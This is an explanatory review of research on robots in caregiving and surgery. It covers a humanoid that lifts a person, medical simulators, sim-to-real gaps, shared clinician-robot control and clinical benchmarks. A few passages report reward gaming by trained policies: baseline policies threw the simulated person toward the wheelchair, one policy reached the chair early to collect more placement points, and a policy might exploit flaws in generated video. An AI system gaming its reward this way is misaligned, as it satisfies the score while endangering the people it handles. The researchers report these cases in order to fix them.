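### Lifting a person from bed to wheelchair

Lifting a person is one of the hardest movements to train. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach it to AIREC, a humanoid on a mobile base. The policy controls 35 joints: 3 in the head, 3 in the torso, 14 in the arms, 12 in the hands and 3 that represent the base's movements. The simulated person is 155 cm tall, made of spheres and cylinders, and has 15 joints. The program varied the person's weight between 11 and 33 kg. The policy became competent in about an hour, with 2,048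 copies of the room running on a single graphics card.

Moving a robot's 35 joints at random almost never lifts anyone, and many of these movements cause a collision when the robot is close to a bed. Miller and colleagues therefore made three additions to the policy's inputs and reward.

One addition, called sparse interaction edges, pairs eight points on the robot with five on the person, at the shoulders, thighs and waist. The policy receives the distance d between the points in each pair, and its reward increases as d shrinks, according to the formula 1 − tanh(d/k), where k sets how quickly the reward fades with distance. This encourages the robot to use its arms and chest as well as its hands.

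Another, interaction-gated transport, multiplies the reward for moving the person by a factor:

1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

Here, d is the largest distance between any of the robot's hands or forearms and its paired point, and d₀ is 30 cm. The factor is close to 1 while the robot holds the person and falls towards 0 when it lets go, so the robot gets almost no reward for throwing the person.

The hinted object path is a curve of 100 points from the bed to the wheelchair. The policy earns a reward when the person's body passes near these points in order. Without the curve, a policy rewarded for getting closer to the chair can steer the robot straight into an obstacle. Later in training, the policy left the curve wherever another route earned a higher reward.

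The team also trained baseline policies without the three additions, five times for each task from different random starting points. These policies sensed the robot's joints and hands and earned points for bringing the person closer to the wheelchair. When the wheelchair was nearby, they typically threw the simulated person, dropped them into the other hand, or lifted them by the head or one thigh. When it was further away with an obstacle in between, one policy carried the person upside down by the ankles, two launched them into the air, one flipped them through a full circle, and only one succeeded. With the additions, every run carried the person in much the same way.

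The baselines threw the person towards the chair because their reward was for bringing the person closer to it. Miller and colleagues' own placement reward had a similar flaw at first. It gave points for accuracy at every step, so the policy learned to reach the chair quickly and earn points for longer, which made its placement less precise. The team then rewarded only improvements in accuracy, which removed the benefit of arriving early.

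The baseline is a stripped-down version of the same system, so the comparison shows that the additions help, but not that the method outperforms other methods. The researchers say they know of no published method that tackles this kind of task by reinforcement learning alone. They had also tried demonstrations, with an expert controlling the robot through a puppet-like device, but the mannequin slipped faster than the operator could react.

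### The same movements on the real robot

For the hardware test, Miller and colleagues recorded movements in simulation and replayed them on the real AIREC at a third of the speed. The policy did not run during the test, so the robot could not adjust if the load shifted. The load was a 15 kg medical mannequin, about the weight of a three-year-old child, with its wrists and knees loosely wrapped together. AIREC lifted it from a hospital bed, carried it to a wheelchair in one of two positions and put it down. The same recording did not always produce the same result, and the researchers mention failures but do not say how many attempts succeeded. They call the transfer from simulation to the real robot "zero-shot", a term that normally means the trained policy itself controls the real robot.

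Four things that the simulation had left out or got wrong caused trouble:

- The real joint controller behaved differently from the idealised one, and the difference grew with speed. This is why the team slowed the replay.
- The real robot stops if its balance point leaves a square 12 cm across. The team added this rule to the simulation.
- The simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, so policies pushed hard against it. A real chair would have tipped over. The team enlarged the chair's simulated outline so that the robot kept clear of it.
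- The bed, chair and mannequin had to match their simulated versions closely in shape and position, and the team measured them to make sure.

As the robot lowered the mannequin, several of its joints also came close to their limits, and its safety stops often activated. The team could not fix this problem.

AIREC is a long way from lifting a patient. Its joints limit the load to about 35 kg, which rules out nearly all adults. The researchers estimate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would require about 375 newton metres from each shoulder motor, and the current motors are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, but Miller and colleagues consider safety the more fundamental problem. Nobody can yet guarantee that a small change in the situation won't cause the policy to produce a dangerous movement. The policy also needs the exact positions of the person's shoulders and thighs, which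 are hard to determine when the robot's arms block the view. The researchers want the next version of the robot to have touch sensors over its whole body.

Strength was not enough to get earlier robots into use either. Japanese humanoids lifted people between 2006 and 2015, with a caregiver doing part of the work. *CART-MPC* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that robots with payloads of up to 80 kg are not in active use in real care, and attributes this to safety and size. In the paper's system, a motorised hoist takes the patient's weight, and a small robot arm only loops the sling's strap over a hook. The researchers trained a model of the strap in RCareWorld and tested the system with a manikin. The system assumes that the sling is already under the patient, the robot is already holding the strap and the patient stays passive. Even so, it looks closer to practical use than a humanoid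 that carries people, since caregivers already use hoists.

### Choosing a simulator

Speed is a poor guide to which simulator suits a medical task, because the headline figure may come from a task with no tissue in it. ORBIT-Surgical runs at about 190,000 frames per second when a surgical arm reaches for a point, but at about 2,000 when it handles a soft object. Ou, Naheen and colleagues (2026) report a similar drop for their newer surgical simulator in *CRESSim-Neo*, from 2 million steps per second for balancing a pole to about 9,000 for pushing a soft object.

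| Simulator | Setting | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive Gym | Caregiving | Six tasks, four robots and random impairments | Flesh that yields |
| RCareWorld | Caregiving | Patients based on clinical data, soft flesh, and homes with hoists | Precise measurements of muscle strength, and large-scale parallel training |
| SurRoL | Surgery | Ten tasks for the research version of the da Vinci | Soft tissue and fluids |
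| ORBIT-Surgical | Surgery | 14 tasks, with up to 8,000 copies running at once | Whole operations, since most tasks are basic training exercises |
| CRESSim-Neo | Surgery | Soft tissue, suction of blood, stitching and ultrasound | Accurate contact between hard objects |
| Rheo | Hospital rooms | Moving trays, pushing carts and assembling a trocar | A patient, in any of these three tasks |

Ou and colleagues have not tested whether policies trained in CRESSim-Neo work on a real robot. Ye, Xu and colleagues did test a bathing policy from RCareWorld on one person, and it succeeded in four of five attempts. The person's build was similar to the simulated patient's, and markers on the shoulder and elbow showed the robot where to go. Some researchers also use simulators to score finished policies, as in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*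 (2026).

### Simulators that generate video

Some newer simulators generate video instead of computing the physics. NVIDIA trained its Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator on video of surgical robots matched with records of their movements. Given a starting image and a planned movement, the model generates video of what would probably happen next. NVIDIA (2026) reports that a faster version, Cosmos-H-Dreams, produces about 160 frames per second on one graphics card, so a person or a policy can steer the simulated instruments live. The released model covers stitching on a tabletop with the research version of the da Vinci.

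This approach could help with things that are hard to program by hand, such as smoke, shiny surfaces and thread, if the recordings contain them. NVIDIA deliberately put failures in the training data, including dropped needles and botched knots. A model trained only on good stitching might show a clumsy movement succeeding.

Each stretch of video builds on the one before, so small errors can accumulate. NVIDIA trained the model on the model's own output to reduce this. The model also outputs only images, which don't show how hard a policy is pulling on the tissue. NVIDIA lists accuracy tests as the next step, including checks of whether the instrument tips end up in the right place and whether policies perform the same way on the real robot. Without those results, a developer can't tell whether a policy has learned to stitch or to exploit mistakes in the video.

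## Measuring what is lost between simulation and real hardware

Before testing a robot near a patient, a developer needs to know how large its sim-to-real gap is. The simplest measure is a difference between two success rates:

gap = success rate in simulation − success rate on the real robot

If a policy succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 60% of real ones, its success rate drops by 30 percentage points. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call this drop the performance gap and distinguish it from the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated world and the real one. A large reality gap doesn't always cause a large performance gap. A delivery robot that steers by measured distances may drive well even if its simulator has every wall the wrong colour, but a small error in simulated friction can make a robot fail at a task that depends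 on grip.

Real trials are slow, so the success rate on real hardware often comes from very few of them. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026), a robot steered a guidewire (the thin wire that other instruments follow through a blood vessel) through a phantom and reached the target in 14 of 20 runs, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 86%, and halving its width would take four times as many runs. The 20 runs covered four combinations of phantom and task, so a success rate of 40% for one combination means two successes in five runs.

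### Why the real robot does worse

Simulated images are usually cleaner than real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues list effects that many simulators leave out, such as lens flare, colour fringes and gaps in depth-camera images at the edges of objects. A policy trained on clean images may fail to recognise an object, or get lost in a room that looks different from the simulated one.

Friction, weight and contact are also hard to simulate accurately. To save computing time, simulators often treat contact as a few points with a simple friction rule, while real materials deform, stick and slip. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of object-moving tasks run both in simulation and on a real arm, one policy put an object in a bin in 9 of 9 simulated attempts but only 3 of 9 real ones. The real attempts failed mainly because the real plastic bin weighed far less than the simulated one, so the robot easily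 knocked it out of place.

Motors and the electronics around them cause delay. In many simulators, a motor produces exactly the requested force immediately. Real motors lag, gears have some play, and manufacturers add filters and limits that the developer often can't inspect. As a result, the robot moves late, jerkily or too far, especially at speed, as the team behind the lifting robot AIREC found. Network delays and safety stops have similar effects, and simulators rarely include them.

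People and soft objects cause some of the largest differences between simulation and real hardware in care work. Most simulators treat objects as rigid and give people preset movements, but a real patient may stop to scratch an itch.

A gap can also come from the scoring. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a simulator may count an attempt as a success when the same result would fail in reality, and advises developers to check the scoring rule against physical outcomes. To find errors in friction, weight or motors, it recommends sending the same sequence of commands to the simulated and real robots and comparing their movements. If the two move alike and the policy still fails, the cameras or the scoring are more likely causes. This check is worth doing early, because a developer can waste weeks making the images more realistic when the real problem is a slow motor.

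### How small errors add up

A robot makes many decisions in a row, so a tiny loss of reliability at each one can ruin a long task. Suppose that a task has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and that one failure spoils the attempt. The chance of completing the task is then:

P(success) = pⁿ

If a robot has a 99.5% chance of success at each step, independent of the others, it has about a 22% chance of completing a 300-step procedure (0.995³⁰⁰) but about an 86% chance of completing 30 steps. A developer who tests only a short piece of a procedure could therefore badly overestimate the robot's success rate on the whole.

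The steps in a real task aren't independent. One error makes the next more likely if it takes the robot into situations it wasn't trained on, but a policy that can recover from its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts.

### Steering a guidewire with and without a clinician

*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw et al., 2026) measures the gap between simulation and real hardware on a long task. The robot is for mechanical thrombectomy, in which a specialist removes a clot from a brain artery after a stroke by threading instruments up from the groin. Many patients can't get the treatment in time because too few specialists are available. The guidewire is hard to steer because the clinician can only turn, push or pull it from outside the body.

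The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation, on a model of one patient's arteries. The program randomly resized and rotated the arteries for variety. The policy received the positions of three points near the tip of the wire, the location of the target, and the wire's recent positions and last movement. It had no information about the shape of the arteries. Training took about 11 hours on eight graphics processors.

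For the hardware test, the researchers 3D-printed the same patient's arteries in plastic and placed this phantom under an X-ray machine. Software found the wire in the live X-ray video and passed its position to the policy, which controlled the robot with no further training. The wire had to travel about 425 mm from the aortic arch, just above the heart, into one of two arteries on the right side of the neck. Each attempt had a limit of four minutes.

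Working alone, the policy succeeded in 81% of simulated runs and 23% of 200 runs in the phantom. This 58-point gap is far too large to be chance with so many runs. Unfamiliar anatomy can't explain it either, because the policy had trained on this patient's arteries. Fischer and colleagues suggest that small errors in control and tracking built up along the route. By the formula above, if the task had 300 independent steps, a fall from 99.93% to 99.51% success per step would be enough to reduce overall success from 81% to 23%.

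The gap is not always this large. *Toward Safe Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Interventions using World Models* (2026), by some of the same researchers, reports another policy that succeeded in 58% of simulated runs and 68% of phantom runs. The simulated test may have been harder than the phantom test because it used arteries that the policy had not trained on. In *Toward AI Autonomous Navigation for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (2026), the group's first phantom test of this procedure, the success rate again fell from simulation to phantom.

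Fischer and colleagues then asked 13 people to do the task with different amounts of help from the policy. Ten were specialists in this kind of procedure, one was a trainee in general interventional radiology, and two were medical students. The participants tried five of the six control modes, two of which had two versions. In the sixth mode, the policy did the task alone.

| Control mode | Who turns the wire | Who pushes the wire | Success |
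|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Clinician | Clinician | 100% |
| Direct robot control | Clinician, by remote control | Clinician, by remote control | 95% |
| Advice | Clinician, with the policy's suggestions on screen | Clinician, with the same suggestions | 92–97% |
| Split control, policy pushes | Clinician | Policy | 38% |
| Split control, policy turns | Policy | Clinician | 92–97% |
| Handover on a fixed stretch | Policy on that stretch, clinician elsewhere | Same | 92% |
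| Handover at the clinician's choice | Policy while the clinician holds a button | Same | 97% |
| Policy alone | Policy | Policy | 23% |

The two split-control versions used the same policy and participants but produced very different results. When the policy controlled pushing, it could advance the wire before the clinician had finished turning it, and the failures occurred when it trapped the wire in the wrong branch. When the clinician controlled pushing, they could wait at a junction until the policy had turned the tip the right way. This suggests that the clinician should keep whichever control can stop the instrument from going where it shouldn't.

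### What the catheter results say about autonomy

The results are strong evidence against letting this policy work alone. In the phantom, any wrong turn ended in failure because the policy could not get the wire back out. The clinicians also took wrong turns, typically one per run when using the robot, but they usually recovered.

Fischer and colleagues are more hopeful about shared control, which they say can make an imperfect policy usable. They point out that several shared modes succeeded about four times as often as the policy alone, which shows that clinicians can make up for the policy's failures. But the experiment does not show that the policy helps clinicians, who succeeded 95% of the time when they controlled the robot without it. The best shared mode reached 97%, a difference of only one or two runs, since each mode had at most 78. The shared modes were not significantly faster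 than direct control and did not significantly reduce wrong turns.

Autonomy had some advantages. When the policy succeeded alone, it took a median of 60 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for the handover modes, although counting only successes leaves out every run in which it took a wrong turn. Participants tended to report less effort and frustration when they could hand over to the policy, but the differences between individual modes were not statistically significant. The best argument for this kind of help is that it might allow less specialised doctors to do the procedure, but a study with ten specialists and two students can't test that.

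Working by hand was best on nearly every measure. It took a median of 29 seconds, less than half the time of direct robot control, and 8 of the 11 doctors ranked it first. Participants always did it last, so practice on the route may have helped. But manual work requires a specialist at the patient's side. A stroke patient in a hospital without one might benefit from a remotely controlled robot that succeeds 95% of the time, though the participants in this study were only in the next room.

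Shared control also works only if somebody notices a failure early enough to step in, and developers would like software to do this. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, a program estimated whether each run would fail and could pull the wire back automatically. Its estimates for successful and failed runs overlapped in the phantom, so a safety program trained in simulation can also become less reliable on real hardware.

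The phantom was easier than a patient in some respects. It had no blood flow or pulse, its walls did not stretch, and the doctors found the friction unrealistic. Tests on animal tissue and live animals can add some of what it lacked.

### Taking over a retractor

In open surgery, an assistant often holds a retractor, a metal instrument that pulls tissue aside so the surgeon can see. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to take a retractor from the surgeon's hand without losing the view. They fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on 1,500 demonstrations that a script generated in simulation, then ran it on the real arm with no further training.

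The policy receives colour and depth images from a camera on the robot's wrist, the robot's joint angles, and the direction the retractor's flat shaft faces. Before the images reach the policy, other software applies an instrument mask, which blacks out everything except the retractor.

Two surgeons each chose 25 positions for the retractor over a draped phantom abdomen. The team photographed all 50 positions and recreated them for each version of the policy. A trial counted as "grasped" if the retractor stayed in the gripper after the surgeon let go, and as "held" if the tissue also stayed where the surgeon had put it.

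The full version grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of real ones, taking about ten seconds. With 50 trials of each kind, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The full version held the tissue in place in only 78% of real trials. The simulator contained no deformable tissue, so the two settings can be compared only on grasping, which is the easier part of the job.

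Wang and colleagues also tested seven versions that each lacked one feature.

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped on the robot | Held on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No practice with missing camera input | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No recovery demonstrations | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Half the training positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| No shaft direction | 84% | 76% | 58% |
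| No instrument mask | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| No smoothing of the movement | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| No straight final approach | 84% | 68% | 36% |

Removing the mask lowered the success rate by only six points in simulation, or three trials in 50, but by 68 points on the robot. Without the mask, the real robot hit the retractor or the surgeon's hand before grasping in 29 of the 50 trials. The full version did so only once.

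### Whether simulated scores can choose between designs

The version without a mask ranked third out of eight in simulation but was the worst on the real robot. The version without recovery demonstrations ranked last in simulation but third for grasping in reality. Across the eight versions, the correlation between simulated and real grasping works out at about 0.29, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship.

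The mask protects the policy from unfamiliar backgrounds, but the simulated test had none because the same simulator had produced the training scenes. A simulated test can't measure the benefit of protection against something the simulator doesn't contain. The features that matter most for transfer may therefore look unnecessary in simulation, and a developer who wants a simpler system could easily remove them.

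Some evidence, mostly from tasks with ordinary objects, suggests that comparisons between policies in simulation can hold on real hardware. In SO-101 Bench, they held on the real arm even though every policy did 9 to 31 points better in simulation. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt the real scene in simulation, then tested three kinds of policy on two tasks, placing a block in a bowl and packing fruit. Success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than in reality, but the policies ranked the same. Both studies compared different policies on tasks with solid objects, whereas Wang and colleagues compared versions of one policy, some of which lacked features meant to help it transfer, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

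Surgical policies seem harder to rank in simulation. NVIDIA tested six versions of surgical policies in its video-generating simulator and on the research version of the da Vinci. Across four stitching tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.70. It was 0.77 for passing the needle through the material and 0.67 for picking the needle up, but −0.39 for handing it from one gripper to the other and −0.24 for tying a knot. On those last two tasks, the policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robot. The simulator sometimes generated a false shape for the thread where it crossed over itself. Six versions are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a developer could not have seen the problem with handovers and knots from the overall figure alone.

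Simulation can still reduce the number of real trials needed if developers first check how well it predicts their results. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a method called SureSim, which combines many simulated runs with a few paired trials, in which the same policy faces the same situation in simulation and on real hardware. Adding simulated runs made the estimate of real performance more precise than real trials alone only when the paired results were well correlated. Developers should therefore check this correlation for each task, and probably again after any change to the cameras or the policy's inputs.

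### Comparing the remedies

Aljalbout and colleagues divide remedies into those that make the simulation more accurate and those that make the policy less sensitive to its errors. The usual way to improve accuracy is to measure the real robot's friction, delays and other properties and copy them into the simulator. This works well for a robot, which stays much the same from day to day, but is harder for a patient.

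Hiding irrelevant parts of the image had the largest effect on grasping in the retractor study, and it needed no real training data. But the policy then depends on the software that finds the retractor, and it gets no image of anything else. The robot has no separate system to watch for collisions, so it might not react if another instrument moved into its path. Masking also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar tools. The robot held the tissue in 64% of trials with a new retractor that had a similar flat shaft, and in 50% with one that had a round handle, where it often closed the gripper too early. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy underestimated the distance to the wider handle.

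Recovery demonstrations teach the policy what to do after an error. The team interrupted a simulated approach, moved the gripper 3 to 8 cm off course, turned it by up to 25 degrees, and recorded a new path to the retractor. Adding 1,000 of these to 500 ordinary demonstrations raised grasping success on the real robot from 78% to 90%, and holding success much more, from 34% to 78%. A robot that arrives slightly crooked may still catch the retractor, but it pushes the shaft as it closes and the tissue slips back.

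The number of demonstrations can't fully explain the improvement. The version trained on 750 demonstrations, including recoveries, did worse than the one trained on 500 ordinary demonstrations covering twice as many positions. The variety of positions seems to have mattered as well as the recoveries.

Neither remedy helps when the simulator can't produce the information the robot needs. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, in which a robot pulls a sleeve onto a person's arm. Cloth simulators become unstable when the arm inside the cloth moves, and they don't calculate realistic forces between the cloth and the arm. The team therefore trained the first policy on still arms and without force sensing. On a real person, the sleeve hides part of the arm from the camera, so a small bend of the elbow can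 snag the cloth before the robot can see it.

To correct this, Hao and colleagues ran the policy on eight volunteers in 192 trials, recording images and force while the volunteers moved their arms. They used the recordings to train the policy further, with force as an additional input. In a second simulator, which stood in for the real world, this training raised the share of the upper arm covered by the sleeve from 36% to 64%. Further training on images alone reached only 44%, so force sensing seems to have helped considerably.

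In the final test, the robot dressed 12 volunteers in two garments that were new to the policy, while they moved their arms as if to wave, use a phone or scratch their heads. Over 168 trials, the sleeve covered 85% of the arm on average. This measures how far the sleeve got, so it can't be compared with the success rates in the other studies. The average fell to 60% when volunteers lowered their arms, because the garment hid almost the whole arm and some people pulled hard against the robot. The robot stopped if the force exceeded 18 newtons, about the weight of 1.8 litres of water.

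*Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (Ban, Nagai and colleagues, 2026) used the least real training. Its robot puts its arms under a seated person's armpits and helps them to their feet. The simulated person was also a trained policy, which learned from recordings of real people's movements and cooperated with the robot. The team varied the simulated person's strength from a quarter of the normal value to the full value. The robot succeeded in 95.7% of simulated attempts at this task, and in 74% at a harder task that also involved carrying the person some distance.

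The team first tried the standing policy on a manikin. The robot moved its arms upwards but did not reliably raise them high enough. They then recorded five demonstrations with a real person, totalling 6 minutes and 26 seconds, and used them to fine-tune the policy. After that, the robot helped one able-bodied participant to stand, at reduced speed and with an operator ready to stop it.

Six minutes is very little data, and the result suggests that the robot had already learned much of the task in simulation. Ban and colleagues give no real-world success rate, so the result doesn't show how reliable the robot became, and nobody can calculate the gap between simulation and hardware. An able-bodied person can also stand up without help, so the real participant may have contributed to the lift. In simulation, the team stopped the robot partway through 60 otherwise successful lifts, and the simulated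 person never finished standing. They report no similar check with the real participant.

The choice between these remedies depends partly on who bears the risk. Developers can prepare masks and recovery demonstrations before the robot touches anyone, but these cover only the problems developers anticipated. Real-world training can fix problems that nobody predicted, but it exposes people to a robot that still has them, as it did the eight dressing volunteers. Shared control can be very effective, as the catheter study showed, but it occupies a clinician throughout, so it is unlikely to relieve a staff shortage. A developer will probably need several of these remedies at once, plus enough real trials to find out whether they worked.

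None of these tests involved frail patients in routine care. The guidewire and retractor robots were tested on phantoms, and the standing robot helped one healthy person. The volunteers in the dressing study were 21 to 39 years old and copied arm movements from videos, except in one condition where they improvised. The researchers made the movements large to approximate tremors, muscle spasms and sudden shifts of posture, but a healthy person can stop moving when something goes wrong. Even among the volunteers in their twenties who provided the training data, most had tired arms by the end of a session. Someone who needs help with dressing might tire much sooner and let the arm drop, the movement this robot handled worst.

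## Comparing robots: existing benchmarks and what they leave out

A hospital can't compare the guidewire policy's 23% success rate with the retractor robot's 90%, because the two tests used different tasks, phantoms and definitions of success. Even two robots built for the same task are hard to compare if each developer designed its own test, and clinical robotics has no agreed benchmark.

### What a benchmark has to fix

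Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SutureBot*, designed a stitching test that other laboratories can repeat on the research version of the da Vinci. They had to fix at least five things:

- the task: picking up a curved needle, pushing it through both sides of a wound, pulling the thread through and tying a knot
- the patient model: a commercial practice pad with six wounds, one for training and five for testing the robot on unfamiliar shapes
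- what the robot may see: images from the surgical camera and two wrist cameras, on which a person marks where the needle should go in and come out
- the scoring: a time limit of one or two minutes for each step, and the distance between the needle holes and target marks in ultraviolet ink, which stay invisible during the attempt
- the number of trials: ten for each policy

The best policy was a fairly small network trained only on the benchmark's own demonstrations. It completed the separate steps in 4 to 9 of 10 trials, and a whole stitch without help in 3. Three larger pretrained models never completed a stitch. The best policy also never completed one under new lighting or with different instruments.

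Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that tests of robots handling objects often use only 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often don't say whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Developers of general-purpose robots have begun to run larger shared tests. *RoboDojo* (2026) tests each policy in 180 real-world trials, ten on each of 18 tasks, using three kinds of robot.

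### Why clinical robotics has no agreed test

Differences in hardware are one obstacle to comparing robots. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson et al., 2025) points out that cable-driven surgical robots vary, and that the positions of their arms and cameras are hard to reproduce. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen et al., 2026) describes this problem in a repeat of the SutureBot test, in which the kind of policy that had completed 3 of 10 stitches completed none of 20. The instruments had worn, and the replacement wrist cameras had slightly different optics. Chance and small changes in the procedure may explain some of the drop, but a buyer should still be wary of comparing scores that two laboratories published a year apart, even for the same model of robot.

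Another obstacle is that most medical data stay private. Besides following privacy rules, researchers need ethical approval to record an operation, and manufacturers' robots are hard to fit with recording equipment. Nelson and colleagues note that for over a decade the main public dataset of surgical robot movements held only about three hours of demonstrations.

The hardest problem is that nobody has shown that a robot with a higher score would leave patients better off. Haworth and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not yet measure tissue damage, thread tension or how much tissue each stitch takes in. A stitch could therefore pass every check and still be tight enough to cause harm. *Physical AI* gives the household example of a robot that may make all the right movements to wash a cup, but someone still has to check that the cup is clean.

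### A bathing benchmark with force limits

*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* describes a simulated test of robots that wash people. The test scores how hard the robot presses as well as whether it finishes. The simulated patient lies on a nursing bed and has a jointed skeleton with soft layers over the forearm, upper arm and abdomen. No muscles drive the joints, so an arm moves when the robot pushes it.

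To make the soft layers realistic, the researchers pressed a real robot arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin and recorded how far the surface sank at each force. They repeated the pushes in simulation and calibrated the virtual flesh so that its force-depth curve matched the measured one. They did not measure the manikin's upper arm, so the simulated upper arm uses the forearm's settings. They also did not measure how the surface springs back after a push. A manikin's surface may also be stiffer or softer than a person's, so a simulation that matches the manikin may not match a patient.

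The robot receives colour and depth images and information that other software extracts from them, such as the outline of the body. It does not receive the simulated person's exact joint angles or the forces on their skin. A policy that relied on these could score well in simulation but fail with a real patient, because a camera can't supply them.

The seven tasks are touching and scrubbing each of the forearm, upper arm and abdomen, and pushing the forearm. Each method gets 20 attempts at each task, or 140 in total, and the angle of the patient's arm varies between attempts.

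For the force limits, the researchers started from published values for the force at which pain begins, which are 100 newtons for the muscles of the forearm and upper arm and 60 newtons for those of the abdomen. They then applied a safety margin:

force gate = 0.35 × pain limit

This gives a force limit of 35 newtons for the arm, about the weight of 3.5 litres of water, and 21 newtons for the abdomen. An attempt passes only if the robot completes the task on the correct part of the body and never exceeds the limit for that part.

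| Method | Completed, of 140 | Also on the right body part | Also within the force gate | Median peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted movements chosen by a language model | 102 | 102 | 79 | 19.5 N |
| VoxPoser | 39 | 39 | 39 | 1.5 N |
| π0.5, with no training for the task | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15.4 N, all on the wrong body part |

In the most successful method, software finds the target in one starting image and fits a set of scripted movements to it, and a language model chooses among these movements. The robot doesn't check the target's position again once it starts moving. It completed 102 attempts, all on the right part of the body, but pressed harder than allowed in 23 of them.

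How serious those 23 attempts are depends on the safety margin. When the researchers raised the multiplier on the published pain limit from 0.35 to 0.70, 100 attempts passed. At the full limit, 101 passed, so only one of the 23 exceeded it. The researchers describe 0.35 as a representative conservative value and say they did not calibrate it precisely. A wide margin seems sensible for frail people, but the drop from 102 to 79 does not mean 23 injuries. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same at every multiplier from 0.20 to 1.00. Peak force also leaves out contact area, and 30 newtons would feel very different through a flat sponge than through the edge of a gripper.

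VoxPoser, which uses language and vision models to map out where the gripper should go, was instead so gentle that it often failed to push or scrub at all. It reached the forearm in 57 of 60 attempts but completed the task in only 20. A benchmark that scored only force would rank it first, even though it usually failed to complete the washing task.

π0.5 is a general-purpose vision-language-action model that had learned other tasks on the same type of robot arm. It had no training for bathing, so its single success in 140 attempts shows only that its general skills did not carry over. It never touched the right part of the body, and even its one success involved contact somewhere else, which the ordinary scoring had missed. Training could make a large difference, since the retractor robot also started from a pretrained model of this kind.

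The researchers suggest using the benchmark to screen policies before deployment. It could help reject a policy that presses too hard, but a pass would be much weaker evidence that a policy is ready to deploy, because the simulated patient never flinches or pulls away, the benchmark doesn't measure whether the skin is clean, and none of the three methods washed even a manikin on real hardware.

### Hospital chores with dependent steps

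Robots that never touch a patient need different tests. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten hospital chores, such as counting instruments before a surgeon closes a wound and taking insulin to a working fridge. Each chore has five steps, and each step starts from the state the previous one left. If the robot parks a trolley a few centimetres off its mark, it has to adjust its next grasp. In the instrument count, a card shows which forceps the surgeon wants to keep. The card appears only in the first image, but the robot needs the information in the second step.

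In the benchmark, general-purpose AI models control the robot by choosing ready-made actions such as driving to a point or picking up an object. Simulated staff and visitors walk through the room on fixed schedules, and the robot fails a step if it moves too close to one of them. But the simulation pauses while the model computes its next action, so the benchmark can't show whether the robot would react in time in a real corridor.

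Jena and colleagues have completed 15 of 60 planned runs, using three models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra) on three of the ten chores. All 15 runs passed the first step, which the instructions spell out. Eight then passed the second step, and four passed the third. Only two, both in the instrument count, went on to pass the fourth and fifth.

Records of individual failures are more useful than these totals. In one run, Opus 5.5 gripped the forceps cleanly and lifted them, but they were the pair the surgeon wanted to keep. A developer who saw only that a grasping task had failed might have tried to improve the gripper. In another task, the robot had to push an infusion stand to within 10 cm of a mark, and all three models left it between 52 and 89 cm away. Two of them pushed it once and used the rest of their allowed actions to look around. Across all runs, 28% of actions repeated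 an earlier action in the same step.

Jena and colleagues ran each model only once from each starting point, so they decline to rank the models. Two successes in 15 are compatible with a success rate from 1.7% to 40.5%, and they warn that even this range combines results from different chores. The forceps result is also ambiguous. Four of the five pairs that the models picked up were curved, so a preference for curved forceps would explain most of the results as well as remembering or forgetting the card would.

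The benchmark itself also has gaps. A scripted robot has completed only three of the ten chores, so some of the others may contain impossible steps. The researchers have tested only one of the 40 links between steps to confirm that the later step depends on the earlier one, and they did so on an older version. Opus 5.5 wrote much of the benchmark's code, and the researchers used the model's results to set the difficulty. No person has attempted the chores for comparison or audited a sample of the automatic scores. Jena and colleagues add that a high score would not be evidence that a robot is safe near staff or patients.

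### Surgical tasks in simulation

*SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) tested four vision-language-action models on eight simulated keyhole surgery tasks, with 50 trials of each. The easiest tasks involve a single object, such as a piece of gauze. Harder ones add similar objects that the model has to tell apart, and the hardest require several actions in sequence.

No model did well on every task. OpenVLA cauterised the right spot in 76% of trials and clipped the right blood vessel in 72%, but it never completed either of the hardest tasks. π0 moved an object to a target in 56% of trials but never cauterised anything. No model picked up a needle in more than 10% of trials, partly because the needle is thin and curved and the models did not learn to turn the gripper correctly. The best model succeeded only once in 50 trials at placing gauze on a bleeding organ, the task closest to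 a real emergency.

The scores also depend on how the models were trained. In the main test, each model was trained on all the tasks at one level together. SmolVLA, the smallest model, never picked up the gauze after this joint training, but it succeeded in 82% of trials after training on that task alone. A benchmark therefore has to set rules for training as well as testing, or a developer could gain a large advantage by training a model on one task at a time.

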